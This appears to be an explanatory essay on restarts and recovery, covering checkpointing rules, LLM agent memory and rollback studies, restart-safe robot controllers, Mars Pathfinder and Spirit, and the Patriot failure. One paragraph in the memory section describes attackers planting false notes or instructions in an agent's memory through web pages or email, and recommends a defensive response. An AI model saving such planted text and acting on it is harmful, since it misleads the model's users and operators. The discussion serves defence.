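Starting a new conversation removes an agent's earlier mistakes from its context, but its stored notes, edited files and any messages it has sent remain. Whoever restarts the agent has to decide what to do about each of these. The agent may repeat a mistake if too little is kept, but keeping too much may carry the fault into the new conversation.

### Saving work and saving the fault

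Ordinary programs have the same problem. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) asked in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* whether an operating system could hide every crash from users by saving and restoring each program's state. They found that this requires following two rules that can conflict.

The first rule, *Save-work*, keeps a restarted program consistent with the output it has already shown. Suppose a program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. If it restarts from a point before the flip, it may print "tails", and the user has then seen output that no correct run could produce. So the program has to save the result of any chance event before showing output that depends on that result. Chance events include the order in which messages arrive and the time on the clock.

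The second rule, *Lose-work*, forbids saving at the wrong moment. For example, if two messages arrive in an unusual order, the program might overwrite a memory address it needs and crash a second later. Saving after the overwriting preserves the damage. Saving just before it also fails if nothing between the save and the crash could happen differently on a second run, because the restored program will repeat the same steps. Lowell and colleagues use the term *dangerous path* for the period from the last event that could have gone differently to the crash. User input doesn't count as such an event, since the user will probably type the same thing again. Recovery is guaranteed to be possible only if the program never saves on a dangerous path. But the first rule requires the program to save if it prints something there, so the two rules can conflict.

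The researchers planted faults in a text editor and a database. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, the program had saved its state after the fault became active. In the Michigan bug counts, at most about 15% of bugs depended on a passing condition. The researchers combined these results and estimated that the rules conflict in 90% of failures caused by a program's own bugs. About 85 of those 90 percentage points come from bugs that would cause the failure again even after a completely fresh start, and only about 5 come from saving at a bad moment.

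In 2002, two of the three researchers compared methods of saving a program's state. They planted faults in three programs until each had produced 400 runs that crashed or finished with a wrong result. The table shows the share of those runs in which each method saved damaged state.

| Program | Its own save feature | A full copy, saved equally rarely | A full copy at every visible output |
|---|---|---|---|
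| Text editor | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| Database | 1% | 11% | 34% |
| Spreadsheet | 1% | 3% | 27% |

Saving more often did more harm than saving more of the state. A harness that records everything after every turn resembles the last column, but the programs in this experiment had to return to their latest copy, while a harness can keep all its old checkpoints. Frequent saving then does little harm if someone can work out which checkpoint came before the fault.

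Lowell and colleagues also recommend checking the state for errors just before saving it, and saving only what the program can't recompute. For a coding agent, this might mean running the tests before writing a note about the code, and leaving out anything it could quickly look up in the files.

### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and the harness adds some or all of them to each new conversation. A false note therefore comes back after every restart, much as a problem in flash memory kept NASA's Mars rover Spirit rebooting in 2004.

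*MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in an agent's memory and tracked their effect on its answers. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 80% of them were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agent quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. The failure rate rose by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when another record or a saved image did. The experiment covered one model and 20 scenes, but it gives a good reason to store the original evidence alongside a note.

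According to *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a wrong answer stored in long-term memory can affect the agent's later answers and plans. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a stored error shapes a later run and the agent then stores its conclusions from that run. Deleting the original error leaves those conclusions in memory. To find them, an operator needs a record of what each stored entry was based on.

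An attacker can plant false notes or instructions in an agent's memory by putting them on a web page or in an email, because the agent may save that text without checking it. If the system later merges several notes into one, it may lose the record of where each came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists both problems among the ways an agent's stored state can go wrong. An operator who suspects an attack should start the agent without its memory and keep a copy of that memory for the investigation.

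According to the same paper, a complete rollback has to cover more than the visible conversation. The harness must remove the abandoned turns from the session history and undo any notes the agent wrote during them. The model server may also hold cached computations from those turns. In an audit the paper cites, such leftovers changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text.

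### Files, messages and payments

Files are easier to deal with, because a computer can restore them exactly. The main danger is restoring files and conversation to different points. If only the conversation goes back, the agent finds code it has no record of writing. Restoring only the files can leave the conversation with a record of a bug fix that no longer exists. A harness can avoid both problems by saving and restoring the files and conversation together. Version control alone isn't enough, since it doesn't normally cover installed packages or the contents of a database.

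Restoring a checkpoint can't take back a payment or an email. If the harness makes a payment and then records it, a crash between the two steps can lead it to pay again. If it records the payment first, a crash can leave a record of a payment it never made. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that changing the order of the two steps can't solve this alone, and recommends transactions, requests that are safe to repeat, or a lasting record of each outside effect.

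A reference number normally makes a payment safe to repeat, but this protection can fail with an LLM agent. A model doesn't always produce the same text from the same checkpoint. This gives a restored agent a chance of avoiding its earlier mistake, but it also means the agent may write a new reference number after a rollback, and the bank will then treat the repeat as a second payment. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed each tool call would take effect exactly once. Users had reported problems including emails sent twice.

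The remedy is to have ordinary code generate the number, and to store it outside the checkpoint before the payment goes out. After a rollback, the harness can look up the number and ask the bank whether the payment went through. The harness should also record used approvals outside the checkpoint, because restoring an old state could otherwise revive a one-time permission that the agent has already used.

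If the action was a mistake, someone has to take a *compensating action*, such as issuing a refund or sending a correction. This rarely undoes the mistake completely, because the recipient may already have acted on the first message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the stored records that justified it. If a record later turns out to be false, the operator then knows which effects to correct. Few systems are close to this, and only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

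### How far back to go

The symptom of a failure is often a poor guide to where the mistake was. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 failed runs of an agent that handled customers' requests at a simulated bank. Five were failures of communication only. In the other 78, the agent took a wrong action or left out a required one. The failure became apparent at the end of the run, a median of 4 required steps after the first one the agent got wrong, and at most 26. In 62 of the 78 runs, the mistake came before the symptom.

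Going back four required steps would therefore have reached the first visible mistake in only about half of the runs, and the misunderstanding behind a mistake can come even earlier. Looking for the part of the run with the most errors isn't safe either, because errors spread. On average, 3.2 more failed checks followed the first one.

Software can narrow the search for the first wrong step but can't yet pinpoint it reliably. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual steps and traces which later steps depended on them. The region it flagged contained the first wrong step in 56 of the 78 runs. But its single best guess was off by a median of 5.5 steps, hardly better than the 6.0 steps for a simple rule based on how recent a step was.

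Restarting a run from the beginning undoes any mistake the agent made during it, at least inside the sandbox. It also discards all the good work, and the agent may repeat every action it took outside the sandbox. It doesn't remove a false note from an earlier session.

### What to tell the next attempt

Zhao and colleagues also tested what information an agent needs when it retries a failed task. They let the agent rerun each of the 83 failed bank tasks up to three times and varied what they told it.

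| What the new attempt received | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 (27%) |
| An assessment of how the result was wrong | 17 (20%) |
| The agent's own reflection on the failure | 22 (27%) |
| A diagnosis by another model | 39 (47%) |
| The diagnosis, plus reminders during the run | 49 (59%) |
| The same, but with no record of earlier repairs | 29 (35%) |

The agent's own reflections helped no more than a blind retry. The diagnoses helped much more, but they came from a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some of the gain may come from having a second opinion rather than from the detector. The last row shows the benefit of keeping a record of which corrections had worked and which problems were still open. Without that record, an attempt could fix one mistake and bring back another.

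A correct diagnosis also loses its effect as the run goes on. Across 173 reruns in three kinds of customer service, 99% of the agents followed the guidance at first, but only 71% still did by the fifth tool call and fewer than half after about the thirteenth, so the full method adds reminders. On the bank tasks, the reminders repaired 13 runs that the diagnosis alone had not, but 3 runs that the diagnosis alone had repaired failed when reminders were added. Those 3 runs received about 29 reminders each, compared with 11 in the 13 repaired runs, so an agent can get too many reminders.

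### Restoring the world and keeping the reflection

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines a rollback with a lesson from the failed attempt.

1. Before every action, the harness saves a checkpoint of the environment and the conversation.
2. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, examines the run if the agent asks to roll back or if a certain number of steps has passed. The interval ranges from four steps for a worrying run to eight for a healthy one. The reviewer can refuse the agent's request.
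3. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the model marks the part of the run that probably contains the cause. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that part at which the obstacle is absent.
4. The model writes down what to keep: facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why this one failed. Its instructions tell it to name the conditions under which an action failed, and forbid blanket claims such as "X does not exist anywhere". The notes leave out the agent's current situation, because the rollback is about to change it.
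5. The harness restores the checkpoint and adds the notes to the agent's standing instructions, and the agent carries on.

In one test, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. A reflection alone would have left the spray bottle where it was. The harness returned the agent to the moment before it took the wrong object, and the notes listed the contents of the three cabinets it had already searched. The agent then went to the countertop and found the soap bottle.

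Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions that need web searches and files. Its average success rates with three models were 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5%, compared with 43.9%, 62.9% and 73.5% for the best alternative with each model. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives two of the models' success rates on 271 science tasks.

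| Recovery method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 70.1% |
| Keep the lesson, don't restore anything | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Restore a checkpoint, withhold the lesson | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with the lesson | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Restore a chosen checkpoint with the lesson | 36.7% | 79.7% |

For the larger model, choosing a checkpoint was clearly better than starting over. The restarted agents averaged 49 steps per task, compared with 39 for those that chose a checkpoint. Each task had a limit of 100 steps, so some restarted agents may have run out. For the smaller model, the last two rows differ by only two or three tasks. A weak model probably can't diagnose its failures well enough to benefit from the extra choice.

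The paper also includes a proof that the best policy free to choose any checkpoint does at least as well as the best policy that always restarts, because a policy with that freedom can still restart every time. The proof doesn't show that a real model will choose well.

Another of their tests shows how a false lesson can make a good rollback fail. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it began by picking up a hand towel. It could hold only one thing, so every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens." The model concluded that the objects were at fault, and its notes eventually listed the cloth as something the agent could not pick up. The first rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel.

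The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start, when its hand was empty. This removed the original obstacle, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again, and its notes still steered it away from the cloth. It ran out of its 100 steps after nine rollbacks. The instructions against blanket claims had not prevented the false note, because the model had misidentified the condition that mattered.

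### Checking a lesson before storing it

A harness can reduce this risk by storing a lesson only after it seems to have worked. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this without rolling anything back. When the program detects that an agent is going in circles or acting on something it never observed, it gives the agent advice and up to five lessons from similar failures. It then examines the next ten cycles of reasoning, action and result. It stores a new lesson only if the original failure has stopped and the agent is making progress again.

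This rule would probably have kept the note about the cloth out of memory, because the agent never recovered. In the experiments, the average score on a simulated shopping site fell from 0.468 to 0.343 when the program stored lessons without checking them.

Human judges agreed with only 82% of the program's decisions about whether an agent had recovered. Ji and colleagues also copied 200 agents at the moment of a failure and let one copy of each continue without advice. Of these, 33.5% recovered, compared with 60.5% of the copies that received advice. The advice helped, but up to 55% of the recoveries that followed it might have happened anyway. Some stored lessons may therefore be credited with recoveries they didn't cause, just as a restart is when an incident was about to end on its own.

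The program also keeps its lessons out of the agent's context until a matching failure occurs. With a fixed set of lessons, the shopping score was 0.364 when the agent saw them only after such a failure, and 0.296 when the whole set also stayed in its context throughout. One agent with permanent advice about failed searches found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Yu and colleagues keep their notes in context throughout, but those notes concern the current task, so more of them are likely to be relevant.

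### One false note and three restarts

Suppose a coding agent has two notes in its memory from earlier sessions. The first is "Tests fail with version 2 of the date library. Stay on version 1." This is false, because the tests failed that day due to the test database being offline. The second is a correct warning that the full test suite empties a database shared with other teams unless the agent sets a certain option.

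A user now asks the agent to fix a time-zone bug that version 2 of the library has fixed. The agent reads its notes, stays on version 1 and spends 40 steps writing its own time-zone code. It also messages another team, advising them to avoid version 2. Its code doesn't work, and the operator decides to restart the agent.

| Restart | Memory | Files | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation only | Both notes kept | Kept | The agent reads the false note, finds the half-written code and continues with it |
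| Full wipe | Both notes deleted | Restored | The agent installs version 2 and fixes the bug, but empties the shared database when it runs the tests |
| Selective restart | False note corrected, true note kept | Restored | The agent installs version 2, sets the option and runs the tests safely |

None of these restarts takes back the message to the other team. After a full wipe, the agent has no memory of sending it. In the selective restart, the operator keeps a record of the agent's outside actions and can have the agent send a correction.

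Rolling back further would not have helped, because the false note was there before the first of the 40 steps. The operator could restore the whole memory to a date before the note, but that would also remove every true note written since. It is better to correct the false note and look for other notes that the agent based on it.

The operator may not know at first which note is wrong, or whether any is. If the agent makes the same mistake in a new conversation, the operator can quickly check whether the notes are involved by running the agent without its memory in an isolated copy of the workspace, with no access to the shared database.

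The corrected note should state what happened and under what conditions: "The tests failed with version 2 while the test database was offline. Nobody has tried version 2 since." The agent can then try version 2 with the database running. If the tests pass, it can replace the note with that result. If they fail again, the old advice may have been right, and finding out took one test run.

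## Restarting robots and spacecraft

Restarting a web server makes its users wait, but a moving robot may keep moving while its computer restarts, as do the people and vehicles around it. The robot also starts up in a different position from the one where its last run began, perhaps with an arm half extended or a load in its gripper. A reset that is harmless on the ground can be dangerous in the air, as in the 2014 AirAsia crash, which followed a circuit-breaker reset in flight. Before restarting a robot, an operator has to know whether it can do without a controller during the restart.

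### The condition for a safe restart

Fardin Abdi, Marco Caccamo and their colleagues studied machines with only one main computer, where no backup controller can take over during a restart. In their designs, every state the machine could reach while the computer is down must be safe, so a vehicle, for example, must not hit anything. When the restart ends, the machine must also be in a *recoverable* state, meaning a simple, well-checked safety controller can keep it safe from then on.

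A fault can occur at any moment, and a computer that has hung can't choose a better command. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, therefore check every command in advance. Their controller sends the motors a new command every 50 milliseconds, and the computer restarts within 250. The motors follow the last command during a restart, so any command may stay in force for 300 milliseconds. The computer sends a command only if it passes three tests:

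1. After 50 milliseconds, the machine will be in a recoverable state, in case nothing fails.
2. After 300 milliseconds, it will also be in a recoverable state, in case the computer has restarted.
3. It will be safe for the whole 300 milliseconds.

The main controller can then be as complicated as its designers like, even an unverified neural network. If one of its commands fails a test, a small decision program sends the safety controller's command instead. If the decision program or the safety controller doesn't finish on time, a watchdog restarts the computer and reloads all the software from read-only storage.

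Jagtap and colleagues tried this by injecting seven kinds of fault into a bench-top helicopter with two rotors on a pivoting arm. The safety controller handled three, such as a command for maximum voltage, without a restart. The other four, such as a frozen operating system, led to a restart. The helicopter stayed within its safety limits and carried on afterwards.

The method depends on a fast reboot. The board originally took seconds to start, and the researchers cut that to under 250 milliseconds by loading only what the controller needed. A longer reboot leaves fewer states from which a restart is safe, and for some machines it leaves none. The method also assumes that the underlying software doesn't fail again in the first 250 milliseconds after a restart, because the safety controller has to send at least one command between restarts. It therefore wouldn't work if a fault hung the computer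 at every start-up.

Slow fault detection, like a slow reboot, can make a system miss its deadlines. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) treats recovery as a scheduling problem. The system must detect the fault early enough to restart the critical tasks and run them again before their deadlines.

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar condition to attacks. After each restart, the computer keeps its network connections off while it calculates how soon an attacker with full control could do physical damage. It then sets a separate timer, which the attacker can't change, to restart the computer early enough for the safety controller to recover. The calculation includes the reboot time, which was 390 milliseconds on the paper's helicopter board.

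The helicopter could run normally for at most 1.23 seconds before the next restart. A simulated warehouse, which had to stay between 20 and 30°C, could run for up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and 44 minutes. Abdi and colleagues estimated that the main controller would be available 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% in the warehouse.

In the harshest test, an attacker took over and switched off the rotors as soon as the connections came back. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but it made no progress along its route. The restarts left the security weakness in place, so the attacker could use it again after each restart. To make repeat attacks harder, the researchers had the software shuffle the order in which it created and ran its tasks.

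### Speed and reboot time

A simple example shows why both parts of the condition matter. Suppose a warehouse cart has 10 metres of clear floor ahead and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its watchdog takes 0.1 seconds to detect a hang, the reboot takes *T* seconds, and the motors hold the last speed, *v*, until the computer is back and can brake. The cart stops in time if

*v*(0.1 + *T*) + *v*²/4 ≤ 10

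The first term is the distance it covers without a controller, and the second is its braking distance.

| Reboot time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 5.7 m/s |
| 1 second | 4.5 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 1.0 m/s |
| 30 seconds | 0.3 m/s |

At 5 metres per second with a one-second reboot, the cart has gone 5.5 metres by the time its controller is running again. It hasn't hit anything, so every state so far has been safe. But it needs 6.25 metres to stop and has only 4.5 left, so its current state is not recoverable.

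If separate hardware applies the brakes as soon as the watchdog detects the hang, the safe speed is 6.1 metres per second, however long the reboot takes. This works well for a cart, but not for machines that can't safely stop, such as drones. A drone falls about 5 metres in the first second after its motors cut out. Holding the last command may be better if the drone was in steady flight, but worse if it was descending when the computer hung.

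The example also assumes that the floor stays clear. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres during a ten-second reboot. The mathematical guarantees are similarly limited to what is in the model. Even for the helicopter, whose state takes six numbers to describe, finding the recoverable states took four hours on a laptop. Such a proof would be far harder for a robot that has dozens of joints and works among people. Its operator can usually get most of the benefit by stopping the robot and having it put down its load before restarting it.

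### Mars Pathfinder

Pathfinder landed on Mars in July 1997, and its computer soon began to reset itself during the mission. Glenn Reeves, who led the software team, explained the cause in a message that December, *What really happened on Mars?*

The computer ran many tasks, and a task with a higher priority could interrupt one with a lower priority. Eight times a second, it collected data from the spacecraft's instruments and passed them on. The failure happened like this:

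1. The low-priority task for the weather instrument locked a shared list that it needed to use.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The high-priority task that distributed the data needed the same list and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task couldn't finish and release the lock.
5. The task that set up the next round of data collection started, found the distribution task unfinished and reset the computer.

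Engineers call this *priority inversion*, because medium-priority work delays high-priority work. Each reset ended the failure by clearing the lock. Data already in memory survived as long as the power stayed on, but the reset postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. The fault remained, and the failure could recur whenever the weather instrument was collecting data and the computer was busy.

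The team had seen the failure before landing but couldn't reproduce it. It became more likely on Mars because data rates were higher than expected and the scientists were doing more. The tests before launch had not covered such a heavy load.

The software included a tracing tool that recorded events such as interrupts and messages between tasks. It produced too much data to send to Earth, so the team never got a trace from Mars. But they had deliberately left the tool in the flight software, so they could run the same program in the laboratory without the risk that adding the tool would hide a timing fault. The engineers kept repeating the day's activities, and the failure occurred within 18 hours.

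The repair changed one setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily gets the priority of any more important task waiting for it. The setting applied to every lock of that kind, and the operating system's makers had left it off to save time. Reeves (1999), in *Priority Inversion*, describes how the makers analysed the likely side effects and his team tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

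He also defends the decision to land with the fault unexplained. The team knew that the spacecraft would reset if the failure happened, and had tested it through several resets during its descent, so they could focus first on the entry and landing software. "We had our priorities right," he writes. That seems fair, since an error during landing could have ended the mission, while a reset on the surface lost at most a day's work. But this reasoning holds only if each reset loses little work and the system can still complete a restart.

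### The Spirit rover

The Mars rover Spirit could not complete its restarts normally. On 21 January 2004, when it had been working on Mars for less than three weeks, its signal dropped out 14 minutes early. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson trace the trouble to how the software handled files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.

At each start-up, a commercial software library read the directories in flash and built a copy of their structure in working memory. This copy included entries for deleted files, so deleting a file freed space in flash but not in working memory. The copy's size depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held. The library could take all the free memory because the engineers had not set a limit.

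When the memory ran out, a task that tried to create a file should have received an error, but another wrong setting caused the system to suspend the task instead. A health check detected the suspended task and reset the computer. The reset cleared the working memory, but the start-up software then rebuilt the same oversized copy from flash and used up the memory again.

The resets had side effects that made the cause harder to find. This table counts in sols, or Martian days, since the landing.

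| Sol | What the engineers saw | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Long transmissions failed, but short test signals got through | The transmissions created files, and the test signals did not |
| 19 | The rover responded at an emergency data rate | A reset had erased the antenna's position, so the next attempt to aim it failed and set off another safety response |
| 20 | The same data arrived again and again | The suspended task had locked the file system, and the task that prepared new data was waiting for it |
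| 20 | The rover would not shut down for the night | The shutdown task was waiting for the same lock |
| 21 | An expected morning signal never came | The batteries had run low overnight, and a protective circuit had disconnected them |

The engineers at first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. They made more progress once they received data showing that the rover had reset many times. The rover kept more than one copy of its software and alternated between them when it restarted, so a damaged copy was an unlikely cause. The engineers had received live data but no stored data, so the fault was probably in the flash memory or the software that read it.

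The rover's restart schedule also helped, because it was designed to give people on Earth time to intervene. After a serious error during start-up, the software waited 15 minutes before the next reset, then another 15, then an hour, and repeated this pattern. One of the first complete transmissions got through because it fell within an hour-long wait.

On Sol 21, the team commanded the software to start without the flash file system. The software created a small, empty file system in working memory instead, and the resets stopped. The engineers called this "crippled mode" and had to select it again every morning because the setting disappeared when the power went off. Reeves and Neilson write that the mission might well have been lost without this mode.

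The team spent the next 11 sols finding the exact cause and recovering data from flash. On Sol 27 they deleted old files together with their directories, which freed working memory, and the rover started normally. But the failed operations and resets had corrupted some stored data, so on Sol 32 they erased the flash and rebuilt the file system. By then they had recovered the records from Sol 18, which a full wipe at the start would have destroyed.

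There were warning signs before the failure. The rover had been reporting its free memory since launch, but in a format that the usual analysis tools didn't read. Nobody had examined data from a test on Earth that also showed memory running down.

A software update in April 2004 made the rover remove the entries for deleted files at each start-up. It also made the rover enter crippled mode by itself after several resets, so that recovery from a similar fault would no longer depend on a command from Earth. The team decided against limiting the library's memory, although they considered that the correct design, because the change might have exposed other untested behaviour. Instead, they set a rule to stop all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

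Spirit had more unexplained reboots in April 2009, and at about the same time it sometimes failed to save data to flash memory. NASA JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* reports that engineers had found no causal link between the two problems, although the events of 2004 made flash memory an obvious possible cause.

### What today's robots record and lose

Ordinary robots now use several of the same methods. *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* describes the watchdog in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a set of tools for running a robot's software as separate processes, and its *launch.actions.execute_process module* can restart a process that dies. *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* explains what Nav2, a navigation program for ROS, does when a robot gets stuck.

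| Method | What triggers it | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot's watchdog | Code that hangs, or a serious processor fault | The last task, the type of fault and sometimes its location in the code | Most of the contents of working memory |
| ROS process restart | A process that ends abnormally | Normally, the process's exit in the launch log | Anything the process had not saved or sent elsewhere |
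| Nav2 recovery behaviours | A failure to plan or follow a route | An error code and message for the failed step | The robot's current map of obstacles |

ArduPilot records most of what an investigator needs from a small robot, including the last message the autopilot handled. After the most serious faults, it also tries to save the processor's registers in a crash dump. Since version 4.5.1, a crash dump prevents the user from arming the vehicle for another flight. This rule is sensible because a vehicle that has restarted properly may look fine despite the fault. The user can override it, but the manual advises against doing so. The rule apparently doesn't cover a simple hang, which leaves a shorter record and no dump.

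Reinstalling the software also removes the block, but it erases the dump. Developers need exactly the same version of the program to match the recorded address to a line of code, as ArduPilot's *Debugging Watchdog Reset Events* explains. The user should therefore download the dump and note the version before reinstalling.

Even a perfect record doesn't protect the vehicle during the reset. The manual warns that a restart in motion "may or may not save the vehicle". To continue safely, the vehicle needs some information from before the reset, such as the home position a drone flies to when told to return. If a drone restarted over a lake and set its home position there, a later return command would send it to the lake. A user's post on the ArduPilot forum quotes the message "Restored watchdog home", which suggests that the software keeps the home position through a reset.

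A robot can also start more cautiously after an unplanned reset. A log from a robot at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI, 2019) shows that after a watchdog rebooted it, the robot ignored its saved configuration changes and paused its schedule. Ignoring saved settings is a mild version of Spirit's crippled mode, and would help if one of those settings were the fault. MBARI's next log, from less than five minutes later, records another watchdog reset, and the rudder failed to start both times. The rudder is an obvious place to look for the cause, but the logs don't show whether it caused the resets.

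ROS does not restart dead processes unless the developer turns this feature on. It then allows unlimited restarts by default, so the developer should set a limit and a delay. According to a ROS Answers post about an older version, the feature detects only processes that have ended, so a process that hangs stays hung. To catch hangs, Nav2 has a manager program that checks whether its main processes still respond. Nav2's source code sets the default limit at 4 seconds without a response and allows a restarted process 10 seconds to reconnect. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in those 4 seconds, unless its motor controller halts it when new commands stop arriving.

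Nav2's recovery behaviours are smaller resets. If the robot can't plan a route or follow one, the program first checks the error code to see whether a recovery could help. It then clears the relevant map of obstacles and tries again. If that fails, it works through this list, trying to navigate again after each successful step:

1. Clear both the map of the robot's surroundings and the larger map used for planning.
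2. Turn a quarter of a circle.
3. Wait 5 seconds.
4. Back up 30 centimetres.

The default limit is six retries. Clearing the maps works well if the robot has recorded an obstacle that isn't there, such as a person who has walked away. The robot's sensors then rebuild the maps from what they can detect now. But the new maps will omit any real obstacle that the sensors can't detect from the robot's current position, which is a good reason to put a bumper or another sensor on the back of a robot that reverses.

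If one of these steps frees the robot and it reaches its goal, Nav2 reports success for the whole trip. An operator who sees only the final results won't know if the robot gets stuck at the same doorway every morning. Logging the time and place of each recovery would show such a pattern, and someone could check whether the fault is in the map, a sensor or the doorway.

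## Scheduled restarts for systems that degrade as they run

Operators can also restart a system before it fails. This makes sense for software ageing, the degradation that builds up with running time, because the operator can restart a server at a quiet hour and warn users. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines the practice as shutting a program down gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. The paper describes its use at the telephone company AT&T, in a system that collected billing data. Operators can also restart a long calculation from a recent checkpoint, which makes it more likely to finish.

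Trivedi and Vaidyanathan report in *Software Rejuvenation* that AT&T occasionally rebooted its telephone switching software to restore its speed, and that the Apache web server replaces its worker processes after a certain number of requests. These restarts prevent failures but leave the fault in the software, as Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi point out in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*.

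### When a schedule is worth its cost

Engineers faced the same choice with machine parts long before they faced it with software. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, give the standard formula. Suppose the operator restarts the system when its uptime reaches *T*, or earlier if it fails. The long-run cost per unit of time is

[*c_r* *R*(*T*) + *c_f* *F*(*T*)] / ∫₀^*T* *R*(*t*) *dt*

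where

- *c_r* is the cost of a planned restart
- *c_f* is the cost of a failure, including the restart that follows it
- *F*(*T*) is the probability that the system fails before its uptime reaches *T*
- *R*(*T*) = 1 − *F*(*T*) is the probability that it is still running then.

The numerator is the average cost of one run, which ends in either a planned restart or a failure, and the denominator is the average length of a run. The formula treats restarts as instantaneous, so *c_r* and *c_f* must include the cost of any downtime.

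Suppose first that the risk of failure is a constant *λ* per hour. Then *R*(*T*) = *e*^(−*λT*), the integral equals *F*(*T*)/*λ*, and the cost becomes

*λc_f* + *λc_r* *R*(*T*)/*F*(*T*)

If the risk of failure doesn't change with uptime, a system that has run for a week is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. A restart then has nothing to clear, so any schedule of restarts costs the operator more than restarting only after failures. If the risk falls with uptime, perhaps because most failures happen during start-up, each restart puts the system back in its riskiest period. Scheduled restarts therefore help only when the risk rises with uptime and a planned restart costs less than a failure.

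Dohi and colleagues studied a model in which the system is safe at first and later enters a degraded state where it can fail. If the risk of failure in that state is constant or falling, the best policy is either to restart as soon as the system enters it or not to restart in advance at all. Restarting immediately is useful only if the operator can detect the degraded state.

The next table assumes that a failure costs ten times as much as a planned restart and that 63% of runs would fail within 100 hours. The intervals come from Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen's worked values, and the savings follow from the formula.

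| Effect of doubling the uptime on the failure rate | Best restart interval | Saving over no planned restarts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | None |
| Rises by 15% | 69 hours | 6% |
| Rises by 41% | 38 hours | 25% |
| Doubles | 34 hours | 46% |
| Rises fourfold | 38 hours | 65% |
| Rises sixteenfold | 49 hours | 76% |

Restarting much too often can be worse than having no schedule. In the row where the failure rate doubles, a restart every 10 hours saves only 3%, and a restart every 5 hours costs 81% more than never restarting in advance.

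Some ageing is more predictable than anything in the table. The server with the 50-megabyte hourly leak, for example, always fails after 240 hours. Its operator should restart it before then, leaving only enough margin to cover the uncertainty about the leak.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery there had not fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

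When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted this count to seconds using only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the result was about one part in a million too small. The longer the system ran, the larger the count and the error became. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so even a small timing error put the gate in the wrong place.

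| Hours since the last reboot | Timing error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 m (target lost) |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 seconds | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 m |

After the battery had been on for more than 100 hours, its software was still running but was searching the wrong part of the sky.

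The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often, run for only a few hours at each site, and shoot at aircraft flying up to twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf, crews kept the batteries in fixed positions and left them running. The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack.

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office receives Israeli data showing that the gate shifts by 20% after 8 hours |
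| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, and says that new software is on its way |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The office did not define "very long" in its warning, although it had enough information to calculate the limit. The Patriot loses a target when the gate shifts by 50%, and the shift is proportional to uptime, so if it is 20% after 8 hours, it reaches 50% after 20 hours. Officials did not do this calculation. They considered the Israeli experience unusual and assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

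The data existed because Israeli commanders had attached external recorders to their batteries. American commanders declined to use such recorders because they feared causing a shutdown. A shutdown would have been dangerous during an attack, but at any other time it would probably have done more good than harm, because a reboot took only 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.
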